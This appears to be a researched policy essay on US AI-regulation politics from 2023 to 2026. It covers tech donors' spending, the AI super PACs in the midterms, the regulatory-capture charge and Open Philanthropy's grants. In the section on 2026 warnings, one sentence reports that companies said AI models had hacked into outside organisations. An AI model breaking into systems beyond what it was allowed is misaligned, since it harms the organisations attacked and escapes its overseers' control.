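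This account is hard to reconcile with the one he gave in July, when he said the tax had decided the matter for him. The meeting also cannot explain why he opposed AI regulation, since he published an essay against it in June 2023, well before the meeting.

Altman contradicted Andreessen in December 2024. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he told the journalist Bari Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said he had attended meetings with the administration and other AI companies and had heard no plan to limit the industry to a few firms. He had an interest in denying such a plan, because OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies, and he may not have been at the meeting that Andreessen remembered. But in the same answer he also criticized the Biden administration, doubting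 that it was competent enough to carry out such a scheme. Both accounts rest on memory, and Andreessen's would need a second witness or a written record before it could count as evidence of policy.

Republicans kept using Andreessen's account of the private meeting even though it was disputed. By March 2026 it had become an argument for seeing an AI company as an arm of the Democratic Party. That month Sacks responded to a video of Andreessen telling the story with the word "True", asked where the Biden staff involved had gone to work, and answered that it was Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety rules. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

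Techdirt argued that Horowitz's and Andreessen's motives had little to do with policy. Horowitz complained on a podcast that they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but never Biden. He had also asked at least six times to see Gary Gensler, chair of the SEC, without success. Jason Calacanis, an investor who moves in the same circles, later said they were angry because Biden "didn't return their calls".

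Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic turn off two of its most capable models and had OpenAI limit the release of another. Dean Ball argued that Trump's testing order, though voluntary on paper, had become a compulsory licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. This was close to what Andreessen and Horowitz said they had feared from Biden, yet Techdirt found no public sign that they regretted supporting Trump. They may have stayed silent because they still had their tax and cryptocurrency reasons for supporting him, or because Andreessen had joined the president's council of science and technology advisers, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* noted.

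### What the 2024 filings show

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC, according to campaign filings reported in Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Andreessen also gave the legal maximum of $844,600 to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party. Together, the two men gave Trump's side about $5.8 million. Isaac and Laura Perlmutter, whose fortune comes from Marvel Entertainment, gave Right for America $25 million.

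Andreessen Horowitz spent much more on cryptocurrency. In May 2024 it announced a $25 million donation to Fairshake, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the industry (Schwartz, 2024). That was more than four times what the firm's founders gave to elect Trump, and Fairshake worked with politicians of both parties. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Andreessen and Horowitz were among the ten biggest donors of the election, but that ranking does not show how much they had spent on AI policy or on Trump.

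Horowitz was not firmly committed to the Republicans either. In October he told his firm that he would make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, although he did not know or endorse her policies. Bloomberg found no record of the donation in the filings available that month.

AI was a grievance for these donors, but it probably mattered less to them than tax and cryptocurrency. Much as Zaller's account of interest groups would predict, they still combined the three issues, and a Republican politician who wanted their support in late 2024 could see that they expected fewer AI rules as well as lower taxes and friendlier treatment of cryptocurrency. An ordinary voter would have noticed much less. The day after the election, Axios' *Young AI just got a ticket to run wild* observed that Trump had not said much about AI.

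### Musk's warnings and his money

Musk was the largest donor of the 2024 election, giving at least $274 million to political groups, according to Bloomberg (2024). He gave $238.5 million of this to America PAC, the super PAC he founded to help elect Trump, which is about forty times what Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Trump's side. Timothy Mellon, the second-largest donor, gave $197 million. KEYT reported that year-end filings raised Musk's total to more than $290 million.

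Musk had been warning about AI for much longer than most politicians. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, although *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) later reported that he had never expected companies to comply. At Schumer's forum that September, he told senators that AI could do good but might also destroy civilisation, according to *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023). He was building the technology at the same time. He had co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018, and started a competitor, xAI, in which Andreessen Horowitz invested.

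Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024. The next month, while funding the Republican campaign, he backed SB 1047, a Democratic legislator's bill in California that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, which would probably have applied to Musk's company xAI. Musk therefore remained concerned about AI risk after he joined Trump's side. In December, Fortune (2024) cited his support for the bill as one reason federal AI policy under Trump was hard to predict.

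Little in what Trump did after Musk endorsed him suggests that Musk brought concern about AI risk into Trump's circle. Trump had called AI dangerous in February 2024 and "very scary" at his dinner with Andreessen and Horowitz, before the endorsement. He revoked the Biden AI order, including its compulsory reports on dangerous models, when Musk was one of his most prominent allies and about to lead a government cost-cutting programme. Trump's renewed interest in testing in 2026 was a response to Mythos and came after Musk had left the government. Musk may have argued for caution in private, but if he did, it had no visible effect.

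Musk's role in the cancellation of the May 2026 signing ceremony is disputed. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that Musk, Sacks and Meta head Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded the White House to call off the order on voluntary testing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks, who had stepped down as czar in March, feared the tests would become licensing in practice and that a later president might make them compulsory. Musk denied any part in the cancellation, writing, "This is false." He added that he still did not know what the order contained and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

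Musk is the most famous American to warn of AI catastrophe, but neither the reports nor his denial suggests that he used his access to Trump to make AI safer. According to the reports, he helped delay a fairly mild safety measure. Musk denies this and says he had not read the administration's main proposal on dangerous models, which would mean he was not lobbying for it.

Republicans were much more receptive to Musk's complaint that AI was too "woke" than to his warnings about human extinction. Axios described him in November 2024 as the leading advocate and funder of AI built on "anti-woke" principles rather than guardrails against hate speech, bullying and misinformation. He wanted fewer safety measures against offensive speech, even though he wanted more against extinction. Republicans who already believed that technology companies censored conservatives could agree with him about speech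 and ignore what he said about extinction. Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" fit Musk's views on speech, but it is hard to say how much Musk contributed to it, because Trump had been attacking AI censorship since December 2023 and Musk had left the government before the order.

Musk seems to have done more to separate fear of AI from support for caution than to spread that fear among Republicans. He feared disaster, but he built the technology anyway and financed a candidate who had promised to remove the main national safety rule. Altman's explanation was harsher, that Musk "wants the most powerful AI in the world to be controlled by him", but Musk was suing Altman at the time. Musk did make AI safety less partisan in one respect. After August 2024, nobody could accurately call support for SB 1047 a purely Democratic position, because Trump's largest donor shared it.

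Musk and Trump quarrelled publicly in 2025, but Musk returned to political spending in the 2026 midterm elections. He had given about $366 million by mid-October, $276 million of it since July (de Guzman 2026, *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again*). The New York Times' final count before the vote was $474 million, a record for a donor who was not a candidate (Stanciuc 2026, *'I've done enough'*). This money supported Republicans generally, so it does not count toward the sums that AI companies and investors spent on AI policy. Two weeks after the election, Musk said, "I'm not MAGA" (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending*).

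### Leading the Future and Public First

Andreessen and Horowitz's spending in the midterms is easier to interpret than their spending in 2024, because much of it went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs concerned only with AI. The network launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given it $12.5 million by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that they had given another $25 million between them by April. Their $50 million total was ten times what they had given to Right for America. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among the network's largest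 donors.

They were copying a method that had worked for cryptocurrency. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author sympathises with AI safety, described how Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Californian Democrat and critic of the industry, when she ran for the Senate in 2024. Its advertisements attacked her treatment of her staff and did not mention cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about. She lost, and other politicians became warier of opposing the industry, although nobody could show that the advertisements had decided the result. The blog said the same approach would probably work for AI and urged readers to donate to Alex Bores, a likely target.

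A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections.

Both networks have one arm for each party, so investors who had helped elect Trump were paying to influence Democratic primaries, and supporters of AI safety were paying to help Republicans. This suggests that the donors, at least, did not think AI policy had become simply a party issue.

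### The Bores race

The two networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary. Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety measure, was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him before the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Using federal records, Sledge calculated a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million he found the networks had spent on all the primaries.

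Bores came second to Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted of a prominent author of AI rules. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose a candidate who opposed it. AI donors also spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, which makes it difficult to argue that the industry bought the result. Anyone considering writing an AI bill might still conclude that doing so attracts millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

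### The November results

After the primaries, the AI super PACs became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres.

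The most widely quoted total for the midterms, $250 million, includes cryptocurrency money. It comes from Molly White's analysis *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Her tracker counts $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 seats. In the competitive races called by the next morning, White found that $74.7 million had gone to the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown still won a Senate seat. The headline about a disastrous night for both industries therefore fits cryptocurrency much better than AI.

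White also broke the spending down by race. Four competitive races were still too close to call the next morning. Among those already decided, she listed more than $200,000 of AI money in these seven, counting money from the primaries and leaving out cryptocurrency groups:

| Race | AI money | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future's side | Lost |
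| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary, from Public First | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Lost |
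| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First; $977,000 for his opponent in the primary, from You Can Push Back, which a cryptocurrency billionaire funds but which focuses on AI rules | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary, from Public First | Won |

Six of the seven Republicans lost, and they had received AI money from both sides of the regulation debate. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its candidate in Alabama also lost. Democrats won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas that night too, so a national swing towards them explains these results at least as well as positions on AI do.

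South Carolina is the best evidence that AI money may have done some harm to the candidate it was meant to help. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to Stan, who gave a somewhat higher figure than White and called the spending the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", a nickname that played on local anger about data centres and had little to do with the risk of severe harm or extinction from AI. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections. Altman, whose company's president had been one of the group's main donors, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

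## The charge that safety rules protect big AI companies

Opponents of AI safety rules argued that the rules would help the largest AI companies by keeping competitors out. In their account, leading firms warn of catastrophe and ask the government to require licences or costly tests. Startups and developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot afford to comply. Marc Andreessen, JD Vance and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, all made this charge of regulatory capture before or during the 2024 campaign.

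### What has to be true

For the charge to be true, the companies' warnings, true or false, must influence lawmakers. The companies must also want binding rules, and still want them once there is a bill. Those rules must burden smaller developers, and the leading firms must gain more from weaker competition than they lose by complying.

The charge depends largely on whether compliance costs every developer about the same amount. If tests and legal reviews cost $5 million a year, a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. An exemption for small developers removes that disadvantage, at least on paper, so the charge is strongest against rules without one.

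### From Andreessen's essay to the Senate

Andreessen published his version of the charge, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for regulation. He borrowed a comparison that economists draw from Prohibition, when "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society and "Bootleggers" supported the ban because they made money selling illegal drink (Andreessen, 2023). In AI, he wrote, the Baptists truly believe in the danger, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He repeated the comparison the next month on a podcast that his firm sponsored, according to Fortune (2023).

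Andreessen thought that the Bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He pointed out that the same banks were now much larger. But banks can grow after a law for many reasons, and he did not estimate how large they would have been without it. He also applied the Bootlegger label to researchers and activists who earn a living by warning about AI. Others later made the same charge against the philanthropists who fund safety groups. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, objected that one of Andreessen's examples was a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern.

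Andreessen accepted that attacking people's motives was not enough. He answered the warnings themselves by arguing that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. A politician could adopt the separate claim about cartels and still worry about AI.

Vance made roughly this charge on 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as running mate. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), he said he worried about several dangers of AI, especially that more believable chatbots would help predators reach children. He also worried that such fears would justify rules that "entrench the tech incumbents". He said chief executives of large companies kept coming to Congress to describe terrible dangers and demand quick regulation, and that a law passed under that pressure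 would probably serve those companies rather than consumers. Morgan Reed, the witness he was questioning, who worked for a trade group for app developers, called this "the normal behavior of any company that has significant compliance resources".

Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, was more dismissive of the danger. In his opening statement at the same hearing, he complained of "hysterical doomsday prophecies". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, published later that month, contains his account of how capture happens. He said wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the power and danger of their products. Their companies then place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write frameworks for "responsible" use, and the companies applaud the new bureaucracy that results. Cruz added the role of former employees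 to Andreessen's account. That claim is fairly concrete, and a journalist or a committee could check it, but he did not name any of the employees or companies. He dismissed the existential dangers as "all theoretical" because nobody had yet seen such damage, which is a weak reason for ignoring a risk that people expect from more capable systems.

### Attacking Big Tech while opposing the rules

Many Republicans already distrusted large technology companies, and the capture argument made a vote against AI rules look like defiance of those companies rather than a favour to them. At the July hearing, Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, described an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies to crowd out competitors. He said that only the largest firms could comply with sweeping rules, and he believed this was why they supported such rules.

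Schmitt also feared that the administration would use AI rules to silence its opponents, and Cruz called official talk of bias and misinformation "code for speech police". They combined the complaint about censorship from Trump's Iowa speech with the investors' complaint about startups. A conservative who did not care about venture capital could now object to AI safety rules because Google and the government would jointly control them.

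Vance's record made the combination more credible. After his nomination, Nover noted in *Vance offers AI contradictions* that Vance wanted lighter AI regulation and regarded companies' talk of existential risk as a lobbying tactic, yet had praised Lina Khan, Biden's chief antitrust enforcer at the Federal Trade Commission, for suing large technology companies. These positions are consistent if his main objection was to concentrated corporate power, although Khan supported AI regulation. Cruz also backed some duties for technology companies, but to address harms that people could already see rather than those they could only predict. With Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, he sponsored a bill requiring platforms to take down fake explicit images of real people, and he wanted to keep children off social media.

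As vice president, Vance also made the argument abroad. In his Paris speech of February 2025, he said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit, according to Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*. This is a reasonable question to ask of any company, and it also gave Republicans a way to answer an AI company's safety warning without assessing it.

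Suspicion of the companies could also lead to calls for more regulation. At his first forum in September 2023, Chuck Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone present, most of them technology executives, raised a hand. In *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, the Brennan Center, a left-leaning legal institute, worried much as Vance later did that Congress was deferring to corporate power, but it wanted Congress to regulate more.

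### What the companies asked for and what they fought

Altman's testimony in May 2023 is the best evidence for the charge. He proposed a new agency that would grant and revoke licences for AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities". OpenAI, his company, led the field at the time, so it had the most to protect. Six days later it wrote that companies and open-source projects below a high threshold should face no licences or audits, but lawmakers could have set the threshold lower.

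Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's framework that autumn shows how licensing could have hurt startups. It gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that needed a licence, but training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 had used less than $6 million worth of computing. An American startup that did the same would have needed a federal licence, unless the threshold had been raised by then.

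Later rules mostly avoided this problem by setting the line much higher. The Biden AI order required reports only above 10^26 operations. SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, used the same number and added that training had to cost more than $100 million. The two figures are of similar size, as a rough calculation shows. A leading chip of that period, Nvidia's H100, could perform about 10^15 operations per second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. The training run would therefore take

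10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 70 million hours of work by a single chip. At $2 an hour this comes to some $140 million. Few startups could spend so much on one model. The exceptions were well-funded challengers such as Elon Musk's xAI, and these had more reason to fear the rules than a company with ten employees did. A threshold in operations also drifts downwards in price as chips improve. SB 1047's cost condition guarded against this, and the Biden AI order had no equivalent.

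OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the best-known AI safety proposal, although the charge predicts that large companies would support such rules. Anthropic criticised an early version of the bill but wrote, after it was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A defender of the charge could reply that a company seeking protection would dislike a bill that exempted its smaller rivals. That may be true, but Schmitt and Cruz had said that large companies welcomed AI safety proposals, and most of them opposed this one.

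Altman had asked for licences in 2023, but by May 2025 his position was closer to Cruz's than to his own earlier one. At a Senate hearing that Cruz chaired that month, Altman suggested that the industry could work out the right standards on its own, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation".

The companies had another chance to accept something like licensing in May 2026, when the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan for a compulsory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked a model whose risks it found unacceptable. Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren, another Democratic senator, described the draft in a letter that October, which 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* summarised for Chinese readers. Citing press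 reports, the senators wrote that executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected and that the administration then made the scheme voluntary. If this is right, three of the leading firms opposed the kind of barrier they had been accused of wanting. Warren and Blumenthal also accused the industry of shaping policy for its own benefit, but they said it did so by weakening the rules.

### Costs for companies outside the thresholds

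A law can still affect startups that are exempt from it. Many startups build their products on open-weight models that larger companies release. If the company that trained a model could be liable for what strangers do with altered copies, it might stop releasing the weights. Startups far below the threshold would then lose a cheap alternative to buying access from OpenAI or Google.

Vague duties can have a similar effect. SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm, a standard whose exact meaning would be unclear until a court ruled. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret it, while a startup near the threshold may lose investors who prefer to avoid the uncertainty. Neil Chilson, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, made a broad version of this point to a House subcommittee in April 2025. He called overregulation the biggest threat to a vibrant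 AI market and said that threats of regulation, as well as actual rules, held companies back (Chilson, 2025). The following month, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told another House panel that American AI innovators were "getting squeezed" (Thierer, 2025, in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*).

Privacy law shows how rules can favour large companies without being designed to. At the July 2024 hearing, Reed described shops in Kansas whose customers come from neighbouring states with different privacy rules. He thought it would be "soul crushing" for a small business to ask every buyer where they lived, but "a lot easier for a multinational company to handle". Cruz added that even "supposedly optional" federal guidance on AI discouraged innovation.

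Investors and Republicans were not the only people who raised such worries about SB 1047. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, listed the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among hundreds of academic critics, as well as several Democrats in Congress. Some of these critics had a stake in the outcome, since LeCun worked for Meta and Ng invested in AI startups. Still, the indirect costs are the most persuasive part of the case against safety rules, because they do not depend on anybody's motives. They are poor evidence of capture, though, since a law could burden startups even if every large company had opposed it. They also support clearer duties and limits on liability at least as well as they support no law, and none of these critics measured how large the costs would be.

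### Sacks and Anthropic

By 2025 the charge had come to focus on Anthropic. That October Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" in an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", according to 404 Media. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging startups.

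Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei published a rebuttal in which he aligned himself with Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic plainly did not want Republicans to see it as an opponent. Reid Hoffman's support cannot have helped, because the LinkedIn co-founder was one of the Democratic Party's best-known donors.

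Sacks was right that Anthropic supported state rules. It had endorsed SB 53, a California law that the governor signed about two weeks before the exchange. But the law's most extensive requirements apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes almost every startup. Sacks needed to explain how such a law would damage startups, and his post did not. He might have argued that it would harm them indirectly. He could also have pointed out that SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans, which Anthropic already did, so the company gave up little by supporting it.

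### The warnings of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both called for slower AI development, after their companies reported that AI models had hacked into outside organisations. Several Republicans in Congress responded with the capture argument, that safety rules protect big AI companies. Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, told reporters that he had heard a lot of "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning attempts to profit from government favours. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) also quoted Rick Scott of Florida, who recalled that when he was governor, businesses asking for regulation really meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell, though he also wanted them to put more engineering effort into safety.

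In the House, Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted large businesses that hoped to use government power against their competitors. Troy Downing of Montana asked why executives who feared disaster did not stop the work in their own companies (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). A company that stops alone loses ground to competitors and may not reduce the danger, so a sincerely worried executive might prefer a rule that applies to every company. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

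Other critics suspected different motives. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News suggested that the companies wanted to look like cautious market leaders before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from data centres, surveillance and military uses of AI. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio saw the share sale as a reason for Anthropic to stop frightening people, and asked how it could invite Americans to invest in a technology that it said might kill them. Critics treated the planned sale both as a motive for the warnings and as a contradiction of them, so it is poor evidence either way.

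Anthropic's critics gained a stronger argument in October, when a federal bill the company had drafted leaked. The bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had broadly opposed. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that it also defined a catastrophic incident as one that killed at least 50 people. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that a senior Anthropic official withdrew parts of the bill after an outcry that left the company on the defensive. Anthropic said that it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed rigorous federal rules, and California and other states had already defined AI catastrophes by the number of deaths. Even so, a company that accepts modest federal duties in exchange for freedom from stricter state ones would be seeking a benefit for itself, one that smaller developers would share and that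 would leave the public worse off.

### Evidence that would separate capture from concern

A company can believe its warnings and still have an incentive to ask for rules that it would profit from. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic could not afford for AI to stop being an oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing very fast. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, made the point more generally in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026): "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

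Spending totals do not help much either. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026, but companies lobby for bills, against them and over their wording. Their private requests would be more informative. A company seeking protection from competitors would likely ask lawmakers to lower thresholds or remove exemptions for startups, while one worried about AI risk would likely accept strict duties for itself even when its rivals escape them. Warren and Blumenthal asked the administration for some of the relevant records, including successive drafts of Trump's June order, the administration's correspondence with companies, and the companies' answers to a 31-question survey.

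When a company acts against its own interests, that is also better evidence of what it believes than its speeches are. OpenAI's pause would be stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm how long it lasted and whether a competitor gained from it. Support for a rule that could block a company's own next model would be stronger evidence than support for SB 53. By that standard, the reported objections to compulsory evaluation in 2026 are evidence against the companies' sincerity, or at least against the strength of their concern, but also against the theory that they wanted licensing.

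Researchers could study whether the rules protect large companies without knowing anyone's motives. They could compare developers just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and see whether those below it raise less money, avoid growing past it, or release fewer open-weight models than they did before the law.

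## Effective altruism funding as a political liability

Much of the money for AI safety work in Washington came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. Its funders, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supported effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The foundation published its grants, so the couple's critics could cite specific ones. Ted Cruz, by contrast, did not name any of the former company employees who he said were writing AI policy from inside the government.

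### From malaria charities to AI policy

Effective altruism dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Its supporters compared charities by the good they did per dollar, and early favourites included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) links the later interest in AI to "longtermists", who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority.

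The reasoning rests on expected value, meaning the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose a grant lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, it would save on average

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives,

and far more if people not yet born count too. The weak point is the figure of one in a million. Nobody can measure how much a research paper or a fellowship changes the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

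The movement also leaned left. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of its members placed themselves on the left. In 2016 Moskovitz announced that he was giving $20 million to help defeat Trump, whom he called divisive and dangerous. Republicans therefore had a reason to distrust EA's main donor before his foundation made its largest grants in Washington. Many other people began to distrust the movement after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been EA's best-known supporter, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

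### The grants that Politico traced

On 13 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his AI order, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported these grants from Open Philanthropy:

| Recipient | Amount and date |
|---|---|
| CSET, the Georgetown research centre | $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND, a think tank that advises the government | $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risk; $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity |
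| Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million in 2022 for its first fellows |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |

Excluding OpenAI, the funding in the table totals about $121 million, of which CSET received $97 million before ChatGPT was released. The Horizon fellowship was by far the smallest item but attracted most of the attention because it placed people in the offices that would write the rules.

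Horizon recruited specialists in AI and biotechnology, paid their salaries and placed them in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay government staff this way. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

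Open Philanthropy would not tell Politico how much it had spent on the fellows after the first grant, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not say what share of Horizon's budget Open Philanthropy supplied. Later tax filings, summarized in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, show that the institute received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. The true share may be higher, because the next two funders on the list mostly pass on money from donors the filings do not name.

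Moskovitz also had ties to companies that the rules would affect. He invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy official, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the body that oversees the company.

Politico's best evidence that grantees tried to shape the law concerned RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed several policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not final. Some RAND employees were uneasy about its new funder. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) describes their worry that RAND had become a way to insert the movement's ideas into policy.

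### The first critics and the replies

The main critics of the network quoted by Politico were academics and ethics specialists, and several were well to the left of Cruz. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the movement's focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely these disasters were. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

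Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also said applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's spokespeople said the senators made their own decisions, and Young's said his fellow, a biosecurity specialist, did little work on AI. RAND said its rules stopped any funder from influencing its conclusions.

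Zwetsloot also argued that Congress needed its own experts so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it. Meta alone reported spending about $19 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2023, slightly more than Politico's figures for RAND and the first Horizon fellows combined. This defence has weakened since then, at least for elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $44.4 million in midterm spending by super PACs that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, against $27.9 million by the tech right's.

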